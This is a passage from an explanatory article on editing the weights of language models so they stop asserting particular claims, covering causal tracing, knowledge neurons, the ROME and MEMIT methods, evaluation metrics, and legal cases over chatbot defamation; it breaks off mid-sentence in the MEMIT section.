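# Choosing which learned associations to edit when a language model must stop asserting a claim

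## What does it mean for a model to assert a claim, and to stop?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. A trained model will continue "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", so its weights must somehow associate the tower with the city, even though nobody entered that fact by hand and the weights contain no table of facts. Model editing, or knowledge editing, tries to change such an association without retraining the model from scratch. People want this when a fact has gone out of date, a chatbot repeats a falsehood about somebody, or a coding assistant recommends software that does not exist.

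Researchers usually write a claim as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An association is whatever in the weights makes the model produce that object when it is given that subject and relation. Triples are the researchers' notation, and a model may not store each one separately. The target claim is the one the model must stop asserting.

### From a prompt to "Seattle"

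Almost all current language models are transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) sets out the arithmetic for GPT-2 XL. With 1.5 billion weights, GPT-2 XL is very small by today's standards, but newer models have the same basic parts.

The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to each vector:

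$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what attention adds, and $m$ is what the MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds. Because each layer adds to the vector, researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions. At token $i$ it draws on the vectors of that token and the earlier ones, never on later ones. The MLP works on one position at a time, with two matrices of weights. Without the labels for token and layer, and with $h$ for the vector that comes from the layer below, the computation has two steps:

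$$x = \gamma(h + a), \qquad m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$$

The function $\gamma$ rescales the sum of $h$ and the contribution of attention. The matrix $W_{fc}$ maps the result, $x$, to a new vector, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ transforms its values. Without $\sigma$, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. $W_{proj}$ then maps the transformed values back to a vector that the layer adds to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability distribution over the tokens in its vocabulary.

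In the Space Needle prompt, the final token is "of", whose starting vector contains no information about towers. Attention has to bring the information that makes "Seattle" likely from the earlier tokens, and many layers contribute to it. Because the layers' contributions add up, several can push towards "Seattle" at once, and weakening one may not change the answer. A strong new push towards "Paris" can also outweigh the old ones without removing them, which is one reason to doubt whether an edited model has really lost a claim.

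### What counts as asserting

"Assert" describes a model's outputs and does not imply that the model believes anything, but the term can still be read in several ways. On a loose reading, a model asserts a claim when the claim's object is a likely completion of one prompt. Meng and colleagues' main benchmark is even looser in one respect, because an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, whatever their absolute probabilities.

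A stricter reading requires the same answer across rewordings. The two readings give different results in practice. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL by constrained fine-tuning (further training on the new statement, with a limit on how far any weight could move), the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one on 99.1% of the edited prompts but on only 48.7% of paraphrases. After they edited in the invented fact that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model put him in medicine or in physics depending on the wording of the prompt, so it's hard to say which of the two it asserted.

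A model can also assert a claim in passing, so a check on a single prompt is weak evidence that it has stopped. The prompt "Pierre Curie often collaborated with" doesn't mention Curie's profession, yet after an edit with ROME, the method that the same team proposed, had made him a physician, the model continued with another physician, Joseph Lister. Similarly, a model might stop answering "Seattle" when asked where the Space Needle is but still include the tower in a walking tour of the city. Claims made in passing may be the worst kind for a person whom a chatbot has slandered, because they reach readers who never asked.

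### Three ways to stop

In 2025 a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, complained about an answer from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. He had typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", and according to Fortune (2025) the reply was that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons. Nothing of the kind had happened. The story did contain true details, though: as noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) records, it had the right number and sex of his children and the right home town. (noyb is the privacy organisation that filed the complaint for him with the Norwegian data protection authority.)

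OpenAI could stop the model from asserting the claim about Holmen by making it say something else about him. This is replacement, and it requires someone to supply a new object. That is easy in an experiment, where the researcher can pick Paris and train the model to give that answer. For a private person, there may be no suitable fact to use.

Or the claim could be removed without a replacement, which the literature often calls unlearning. Training then has no new answer as its target and only makes the old one less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to one, something else becomes more likely. If the change only lowers the probability of the word "murder", the next story might be about fraud. A good removal would have to change whatever makes a crime story likely after this man's name, without affecting what the model has learned about his home town.

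The model could also decline to answer. A refusal changes how the model responds to a kind of question, but the association with murder can stay in the weights. OpenAI took a similar position in an earlier case. noyb says that when it asked OpenAI to correct a public figure's date of birth, the company answered that it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. noyb objects that the false information then remains in the system. In Holmen's case, noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model.

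Some remedies don't change the model's weights. A filter can intercept the answer before the user sees it, or the system can fetch documents and add them to the prompt. ChatGPT now fetches documents when someone asks who a person is, which stopped it from giving the false answer about Holmen.

### How researchers test an edit

Three tests have become standard, though their names vary from paper to paper. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, write them as formulas. Let $f$ be the original model, $f^*$ the edited one and $o^*$ the new object, and let $\mathbb{I}$ equal 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

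$$\text{success on the prompt: } \mathbb{I}[f^*(q^{rel}) = o^*]$$

$$\text{success on paraphrases: } \mathbb{I}[f^*(q^{gen}) = o^*]$$

$$\text{locality: } \mathbb{I}[f^*(q^{loc}) = f(q^{loc})]$$

The query $q^{rel}$ is the edited question, $q^{gen}$ is a rewording of it, and $q^{loc}$ is an unrelated question. The locality formula compares the edited model's answer with the answer the model gave before the edit, not with the correct answer, so a model that repeats an old mistake on an unrelated question still passes.

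Whether a test detects an edit's side effects depends heavily on which unrelated questions it uses. With questions drawn from a broad pool of facts, Meng and colleagues could hardly tell editing methods apart, since accuracy was between 23% and 25% for all of them and 24.2% for the unedited model. They then asked about neighbours, meaning other subjects for which the old object is correct. If an edit moves something from Seattle to Paris, for example, its neighbours are other things in Seattle. On the larger model GPT-J, plain fine-tuning succeeded on every edited prompt, but the share of neighbour questions on which the model favoured the correct object over the new one fell from 83.0% to 10.3%.

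None of these scores means much alone. For example, an unedited model has perfect locality. Raising one score can also lower another, even when the weights never change. In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied edits made only by putting examples in the prompt. An earlier system, which learned to choose the examples by edit success alone, reached 87.1% success on a small Llama model, but neighbouring facts survived only 41.0% of the time. When the team also penalised damage to neighbouring facts, survival rose to 63.4%, with edit success at 91.1%. Their definition of generality is wider than the formula above because it includes questions whose answers depend logically on the edited fact, but they test only paraphrases.

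A bigger gap for the present question is that the formulas for the prompt and its paraphrases both contain the replacement answer $o^*$, which a request to stop asserting a claim doesn't provide. The obvious substitute is to check that the model no longer gives the old answer, but a model that produces gibberish or nothing also passes that check.

### Software packages that do not exist

That weakness shows up in a study of coding assistants. Programmers download ready-made pieces of software, called packages, by name, and language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names and publish malicious code under it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, tried to stop these recommendations by editing three open models, DeepSeekCoder, Qwen3 and Llama-3.1, each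 with 7 to 8 billion weights. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1 was asked for tools to work with ECMWF software and listed two real packages, cffi and iris, and two invented ones, ecmwfr and pyeawr.

The team gave each model every prompt five times and checked each recommended name against PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They kept the prompts for which more than half of the answers contained an invented name, which left between 609 and 1,134 prompts per model. From these they drew four sets of 50 for editing and held back the rest. Their method, BOUND, first scores each weight matrix by how strongly it affects the model's preference for invented names over real ones, and picks the top five. It then trains small add-on matrices for those five to make real names more likely and invented names less likely, while keeping the model's predictions steady on related prompts.

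Across the three models, the share of recommended package names that were invented fell from 44.6% to 9.0% on the edited prompts (a 79.9% cut) and from 44.2% to 15.3% on the held-back prompts (a 65.4% cut). The share of answers with at least one real package rose from 80% to 85% on the edited prompts. "Real" means only that the package exists, so this doesn't measure whether the advice was good. When the models wrote whole programs, which was not the task they were trained on, the invented share fell by only 12.8%.

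On Llama-3.1, ROME cut the share of answers containing an invented package name from 83% to 16%, but it also cut the share containing any real package from 81.5% to 1.1%. Of the few names the model still produced, 43% were invented, the same share as before the edit. ROME had mostly stopped the model from naming packages, so anyone who counted only false claims would have judged the edit a success. The comparison is not entirely fair, because ROME is designed for facts with a clear subject, and a request for useful packages has none.

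Liu and colleagues also ran BOUND on randomly picked matrices. On a sample of the held-out prompts, the invented share was about 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for the chosen matrices. Choosing the matrices therefore helped, but random matrices gave most of the improvement.

### What a court order leaves open

Requests about people and organisations tend to be written in legal language. On 6 August 2025 the account of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on X with a list of German institutions that supposedly depended on state funding. The account included Campact, a campaigning association, and claimed that a high share of its money came from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and xAI offered nothing to support the claim. On 23 September Hamburg's regional court, LG Hamburg (2025), issued a preliminary injunction that forbids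 xAI to assert or spread the claim as it appeared in that post, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The injunction applied even though a machine had written the post, because xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on its account. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, xAI must in practice ensure that Grok no longer makes the claim.

The court did not say how xAI should do this, or address whether the claim came from Grok's weights or from documents it had retrieved. It did not prescribe a different statement about Campact's finances, so replacement, removal and refusal all seem to be allowed.

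If the claim came from the weights, an engineer could look for the association that leads from "Campact" to federal money. But the post started with institutions that depend on state funding and arrived at Campact as an example. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, so changing both takes two edits. The same list names environmental groups such as BUND and NABU as recipients of public money, and the model may have included Campact because it associates Campact with groups of that sort. The model may also have learned other supporting facts from which it could infer the claim again.

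LG München I (2026), a judgment against Google, partly traces how AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, came to accuse a publishing house of running subscription scams. The source listed first was a law firm's warning about a different company, and none of the linked pages connected that company with the publisher, so the summary had added the connection itself. The court forbade eight separate claims about the publisher, including the scams, the connection and the frequent changes of name. A later version of the summary told users not to confuse the two businesses, which amounts to replacing the claim. These summaries draw on retrieved pages, so the weights may have played a small part. If a model had learned all of this in training, though, the warning about the other company might well be true and worth keeping, and the edit would need to remove the false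 connection. The court's list specifies which claims the model must stop asserting, but whoever edits the weights has to choose which associations to change.

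## How do researchers find the weights behind a fact?

Researchers have to find an association before they can change it. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and its weights aren't labeled with the facts they help store. Researchers therefore damage, restore or switch off parts of the computation while the model answers a question, and see how this affects the answer. Most of this work starts from a hypothesis about what the MLP layers do.

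### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLPs contain about two thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed to read each MLP as a memory made of pairs. The key of a pair matches a pattern in the text, and the value is what the layer writes when that pattern turns up. This reading follows from the arithmetic. If $k_i$ is row $i$ of the first matrix, $W_{fc}$, and $v_i$ is column $i$ of the second, $W_{proj}$, then the output of the MLP is

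$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The product $k_i \cdot x$ is large when the input vector $x$ points in the same direction as the key. The function $\sigma$ turns this product into a coefficient, which is at or near zero for a poor match, and the layer adds up the values weighted by their coefficients. Each key-value pair is one neuron, and its coefficient is the neuron's activation. If one neuron had a key that matched only the Space Needle and a value that made "Seattle" likely, changing the association would be easy.

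Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. They collected the 25 training texts that activated each key most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the texts often just ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

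The evidence on values was weaker. The team compared the token that each value made most likely with the token that came next in the text that best matched its key. The two agreed for almost no pairs in the lower ten layers and for at most 3.5% of pairs in the upper layers, though that is far above chance (0.0004%).

A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the key-value pairs in a layer, so each output combined hundreds of values. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual pair in it. Because a prediction usually comes from a mixture of values, there may be no single value to change.

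Meng and colleagues apply the key-value idea at a coarser scale, treating the whole vector of activations, $\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$, as one key, which the matrix $W_{proj}$ maps to one value. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) point out in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* that a layer then has infinitely many possible keys instead of a fixed number. If facts belong to individual neurons, one could remove a fact by switching off the few neurons that matter. But if a fact depends on how the whole matrix maps an input, the weights that produce "Seattle" also produce the answers to other questions, and any edit has to avoid changing those answers.

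### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times to find out which internal states matter when a model recalls a fact.

In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the researchers record the vector at every token and layer, along with the probability of "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of the starting vectors. This removes much of the information about which building the prompt concerns, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.

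In the third run, the researchers use the corrupted prompt again, but at one token and one layer they replace the corrupted vector with the one they recorded in the clean run. All later computation proceeds normally. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the replacement vector contained enough information to restore the answer.

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the right object in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ for its probability when the vector at token $i$ and layer $l$ is restored. The total effect is what the noise takes away, and the indirect effect is what the restored vector gives back:

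$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | |
| Corrupted, with layer 15 restored at the last token of "Space Needle" | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Corrupted, with layer 15 restored at "is" | 0.12 | 0.02 |

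The total effect is 0.70. Restoring the vector at the end of the subject's name recovers more than half of it, and restoring the vector at "is" recovers almost nothing. The indirect effects of different vectors need not add up to the total effect. The vector at layer 15 feeds into the one at layer 16, so both of their indirect effects can include the same information.

When Meng and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL in 2022, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring vectors had the largest effect in two regions. One was the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring the single vector after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss.

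The team then restored only what the MLPs add to the vector, or only what attention adds. At the last subject token, the MLPs' contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Since a single layer adds little, these tests restore several neighbouring layers together, so they point to a range of layers rather than a single one.

To test whether the restored information has to pass through the MLPs, the researchers also restored a vector while holding that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one in higher layers worked almost as well as before. They therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add the subject's properties to it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the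 middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well.

Causal tracing works only if the model already gives the right answer. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-2 models whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" were plausible. The models did badly, and their traces showed no pattern. After the team fine-tuned the models on the task, the traces showed clear peaks at the subject, the verb and the object. A claim a model asserts confidently should therefore be easier to trace than a supporting fact it gets right only some of the time.

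### Gathering attributes, then extracting one

Causal tracing does not show what the vector at the end of the subject's name contains. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

They first blocked the flow of information between tokens. Attention gives each earlier token a weight, and setting that weight to zero stops the current token from drawing on the earlier one. They blocked the prompt's last token from drawing on the subject's tokens, across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the last token from drawing on the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, lowered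 it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation first and the information about the subject afterwards.

To read the subject's vector, the researchers converted it into token probabilities as if it were the last layer's output. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The researchers then compared the 50 most likely tokens with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share that matched rose through the layers to nearly half. The same conversion can be used to look for intermediate entities when a question takes two steps.

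Most of these attributes come from the early MLPs. When the team set the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the last subject token, the share of matching tokens fell by about 88% in GPT-2 XL. Doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%.

By the middle of the network, the vector for the Space Needle probably contains information about towers, tourism and Washington State as well as "Seattle". Later attention layers have to extract the attribute that the prompt asks for. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer's update to the last token had the model's final answer as its top-ranked token. Before this extraction, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention does more than copy the most prominent attribute. MLPs at the last token supplied the answer in only 31.3% of the prompts.

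Some attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, seem to store facts themselves. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network.

This account matches that of Meng and colleagues on what the MLPs do at the end of the subject's name, but it gives attention a larger role. The apparent disagreement over "early" and "middle" layers is partly a matter of wording, since layer 15 of 48 could be called either. To stop the model from saying "Seattle", one could change the MLPs that add Seattle to the tower's attributes, though this might also affect prompts that never ask for the tower's location. One could instead change the attention heads that pick out Seattle, but this might affect answers about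 other buildings whose cities the same heads extract.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Converting a vector from the middle of the network into token probabilities is only approximate, and it is least accurate in the early layers. Also, blocking attention in some layers doesn't remove information that reached the last token in earlier layers, which is why the team blocked several layers at once.

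### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched at a much finer scale. They worked with BERT, an older 12-layer model that fills in a missing word instead of continuing a text. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave every MLP neuron a score:

$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

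Here $\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and $P$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the activation in the brackets. The integral adds up the changes in $P$ as the activation rises from zero to its normal value. As written, the formula gives an exact score of $P(\bar{w}_i) - P(0)$, which is how much the probability of the right answer would fall if this neuron's activation were set to zero. The team approximated the integral in 20 steps.

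A high-scoring neuron might respond to the grammar of a prompt and have nothing to do with Ireland. To filter out such neurons, the researchers wrote each fact in several ways and kept the neurons that scored highly for most wordings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, partly because they adjusted the threshold until the average lay between two and five.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Silencing neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered it by just 1.5%. Two facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, but two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 on average, so silencing the neurons for Ireland's capital could also affect the model's answer for France's.

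Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, doubt that such neurons store facts. They applied the same search to grammar and found that one BERT neuron mattered for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Silencing the second neuron also made other plural words such as "several" less likely, which suggested that it represented grammatical number. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which mostly appears next to plural nouns but isn't a plural word, as "scattered rioting" shows. The neuron seems to reflect which words occur together.

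Silencing the neurons also rarely changed the model's choices. In the grammar tests, at most 5.2% flipped. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation of two other models in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues also criticize Meng and colleagues' work. After a ROME edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Many traces of individual facts also lacked the clear division between early and late regions seen in the average. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

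The grammar result alone can't settle this, since a memory could hold both grammar and facts. The toothache example is stronger evidence, because a model that had stored a fact about dentists should not treat two names for the same complaint differently. Dai and colleagues have evidence for the opposite view. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence that called Dublin the country's capital, and much less to one that called it an iconic destination in Ireland, so they weren't responding only to the two names. But only the first sentence contains the word "capital", so a neuron that had only learned which words go together would show the same difference.

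For someone who wants a model to stop asserting a claim, whether each wording has its own pattern matters more than whether these patterns count as "knowledge." If "toothache" and "tooth pain" lead to "dentist" through separate associations, a researcher who finds and edits one leaves the other unchanged.

### Enough, needed, or merely present

These methods test for different things, though papers often describe all their results as where a fact is "stored". Causal tracing shows which states are *enough* to restore an answer after damage. Blocking attention, or zeroing the output of a layer or neuron, shows which parts the model *needs*. Reading a vector as tokens, or noting which texts activate a neuron, shows only what *correlates* with the answer, which may be something the model doesn't use.

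Redundancy can make the first two kinds of test give different results. If two layers each promote "Seattle" strongly enough to produce the answer alone, causal tracing finds both, but a test that switches off one layer at a time finds neither. Removing the association would require changing both layers, so it is risky to rely only on tests of whether a layer is necessary.

Researchers can also wrongly conclude that an early MLP stores a fact. Switching it off can ruin the answer even if the fact is stored elsewhere, because early layers may have to combine fragments of a name before later layers can identify the subject. This could explain some of the 88% drop in GPT-2 XL.

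Causal tracing adds noise only to the subject, so it cannot find associations triggered by other words in the prompt. Benz and colleagues found a likely case in GPT-2 XL. Given "The Space Needle is located in downtown", the model had "Seattle" among its ten most likely tokens by layer 3, although causal tracing identified layer 18. When the prompt was reworded to put "downtown" earlier in the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared at such an early layer. The researchers suspect that the model links "downtown" directly to "Seattle", and that link would remain after an edit to the tower's associations.

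Tracing identifies vectors, so researchers must still infer which weights are responsible for the fact. If restoring an MLP's output brings back "Seattle", the matrix that produced that output is an obvious candidate, though its input already depends on earlier layers. Tracing alone can't establish whether the traced layer is the best one to edit.

### What changes in newer models

The pattern in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, carries over only partly to newer models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the traces on 17 models with up to 14 billion weights. For each model, they used 100 facts it answered correctly. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring the early MLPs at the last subject token had the largest effect, as in the older work. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers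 also had a large effect.

Choe and colleagues ran two follow-up tests, which gave conflicting evidence about the role of attention. In the small Qwen model, holding the most influential attention layers at their corrupted values reduced the effect of restoration by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLPs. But when they set the output of five consecutive attention layers to zero, the model's top 50 tokens contained far fewer words related to the subject. They trust the second test more, because information can take other routes through attention when one is blocked. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention.

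That conclusion seems too strong. Early attention may be enough to restore an answer in these models, but other parts may also be able to do so, and the first test suggests that the MLPs still matter a great deal. The second test also counts related words rather than correct answers. The results don't split cleanly by model family either. A LLaMA model with 3 billion weights depended on early attention in the second test, and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion gave inconsistent results. Engineers would do well to run the tests on the specific model they need to edit.

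*PRISM Edit* (2026) uses causal tracing on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to separate the effect of the subject from that of the date, for 500 facts whose answers change over time. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The causal effect again peaks at the last subject token in the early to middle MLPs, but the peak is weaker than in left-to-right models, even among facts that the models recall with similar confidence. Recall in masked diffusion models therefore seems to be spread across more of the network.

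Even within one model, the traced layer can depend on the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues used three different prompts about the Eiffel Tower's location and traced the fact to layers 16, 12 and 20 of GPT-2 XL. For the Space Needle's location, they got layers 18 and 14. They tried only a few examples, so these figures don't show how common such shifts are. The layers tended to fall in the same part of the network, and causal tracing can probably only narrow a fact's location to a range of several layers.

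## How does an edit change what the weights say?

Causal tracing points to a few MLP layers but doesn't show which weights in them to change, or by how much. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues proposed together with causal tracing, changes a single matrix. In GPT-2 XL, this is $W_{proj}$, the second MLP matrix of layer 18, written here as $W$. It maps a key $k$, the vector of neuron activations, to a value $Wk$ that the layer adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds the tower's key and a value that leads to "Paris", then replaces $W$ with a matrix that maps the key to that value.

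### The key and the value

The activations at the end of "Space Needle" vary slightly with the text before the name. ROME therefore runs the model on short random passages $x_j$ that end with the subject $s$, and averages the activations at its last token:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

To find the value, ROME searches by gradient descent for a vector $z$ that would produce "Paris" if the layer wrote it at the end of the tower's name. The weights stay fixed during this search. The best $z$ minimises

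$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z[\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

where $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place of the layer's output, $p$ is the prompt and $o^*$ is the new object. The first term is small when "Paris" is likely. The second is a KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. It compares the predictions after $p'$, "Space Needle is a", with those of the unedited model, so that the tower remains a tower.

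The second term matters because the key represents only the subject. This key is the same whether the prompt continues with a question about the tower's city or its architect, so a new value replaces everything that this layer adds about the tower. The penalty doesn't always prevent damage. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

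The search finds a value strong enough to outweigh any push towards "Seattle" from other layers, which ROME leaves in place.

### Solving for the new matrix

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the matrix already stores, and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training found the matrix with the smallest squared error, $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $WC = VK^T$, with $C = KK^T$. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ should solve the same problem with one added constraint:

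$$\min_{\hat{W}} \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint, the condition becomes $\hat{W}C = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the old condition leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$, and therefore

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying the first equation by $k_*$ and setting the result equal to $v_*$ gives the expression for $\Lambda$. Its numerator is the gap between the desired value and the current one. Its denominator is a number that scales the change so that $k_*$ returns exactly $v_*$. The change has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of the vector $C^{-1}k_*$.

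The value of any other key $k$ also moves, by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a key that the edit does not affect. Nobody has a list of the keys a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$, up to a scale factor that cancels, from 100,000 activation vectors sampled from Wikipedia text. They sample from every token, not just names, so $C$ protects whatever is common in ordinary text and gives no special weight to facts.

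### An edit small enough to do by hand

Suppose that keys and values have two numbers each instead of thousands. In a value, the first number is a push towards "Seattle" and the second a push towards "Paris". The matrix stores three Seattle landmarks with invented keys:

| Subject | Key | Value before | After the edit with $C$ ignored | After ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
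| Pike Place Market | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Smith Tower | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) |

The target for the Space Needle is (0, 1), so the gap is (−1, 1). The three keys give

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix}2/3\\ -1/3\end{pmatrix}$$

and a denominator of 2/3. The edit is then

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\tfrac{1}{2}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1.5\\ 1 & -0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

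If the identity matrix replaces $C$, the market's output moves by the whole gap and ends up tied between the two cities, because its key contains the Space Needle's. ROME halves that movement but also moves the output for the Smith Tower, whose key does not overlap with the Space Needle's. The total squared error over the two neighbours falls from 2 to 1.

Some damage is unavoidable here because the three keys lie in two dimensions. Without the Smith Tower's key, ROME could have edited the Space Needle association without changing the output for the market at all.

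### The first results

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. The table gives the scores for GPT-J on 2,000 of these edits. The first two columns show the share of prompts on which the model assigned the new object a higher probability than the old one, and the last shows the share of neighbour prompts on which the correct object still had the higher probability.

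| GPT-J | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning got nearly 90% of the neighbouring prompts wrong because its loss rewarded the new object without penalising changes to other subjects. Constrained fine-tuning protected the answers to those prompts but failed on half the paraphrases. Of these methods, only ROME did well on all three tests.

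Editing knowledge neurons in GPT-2 XL succeeded on 28.7% of prompts, hardly better than the 22.2% on which the unedited model already gave the new object a higher probability than the original. Finding neurons that affect an answer evidently doesn't give us a good way to change it.

### Thousands of edits at once

ROME makes one edit at a time, and the damage from repeated edits adds up. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J one after another. The model then gave the right answer for only 21.0% of them, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. With MEMIT, the method the paper introduces, the model gave the right answer for 96.7% of the inserted facts, and its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%.

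MEMIT edits a range of layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each new fact $i$, it finds a vector $z_i$ that would produce the new object if it replaced $h_i^L$, the vector after the last edited layer $L$ at the end of the subject's name. It then works upwards, and at layer $l$ it aims to close this part of the remaining gap:

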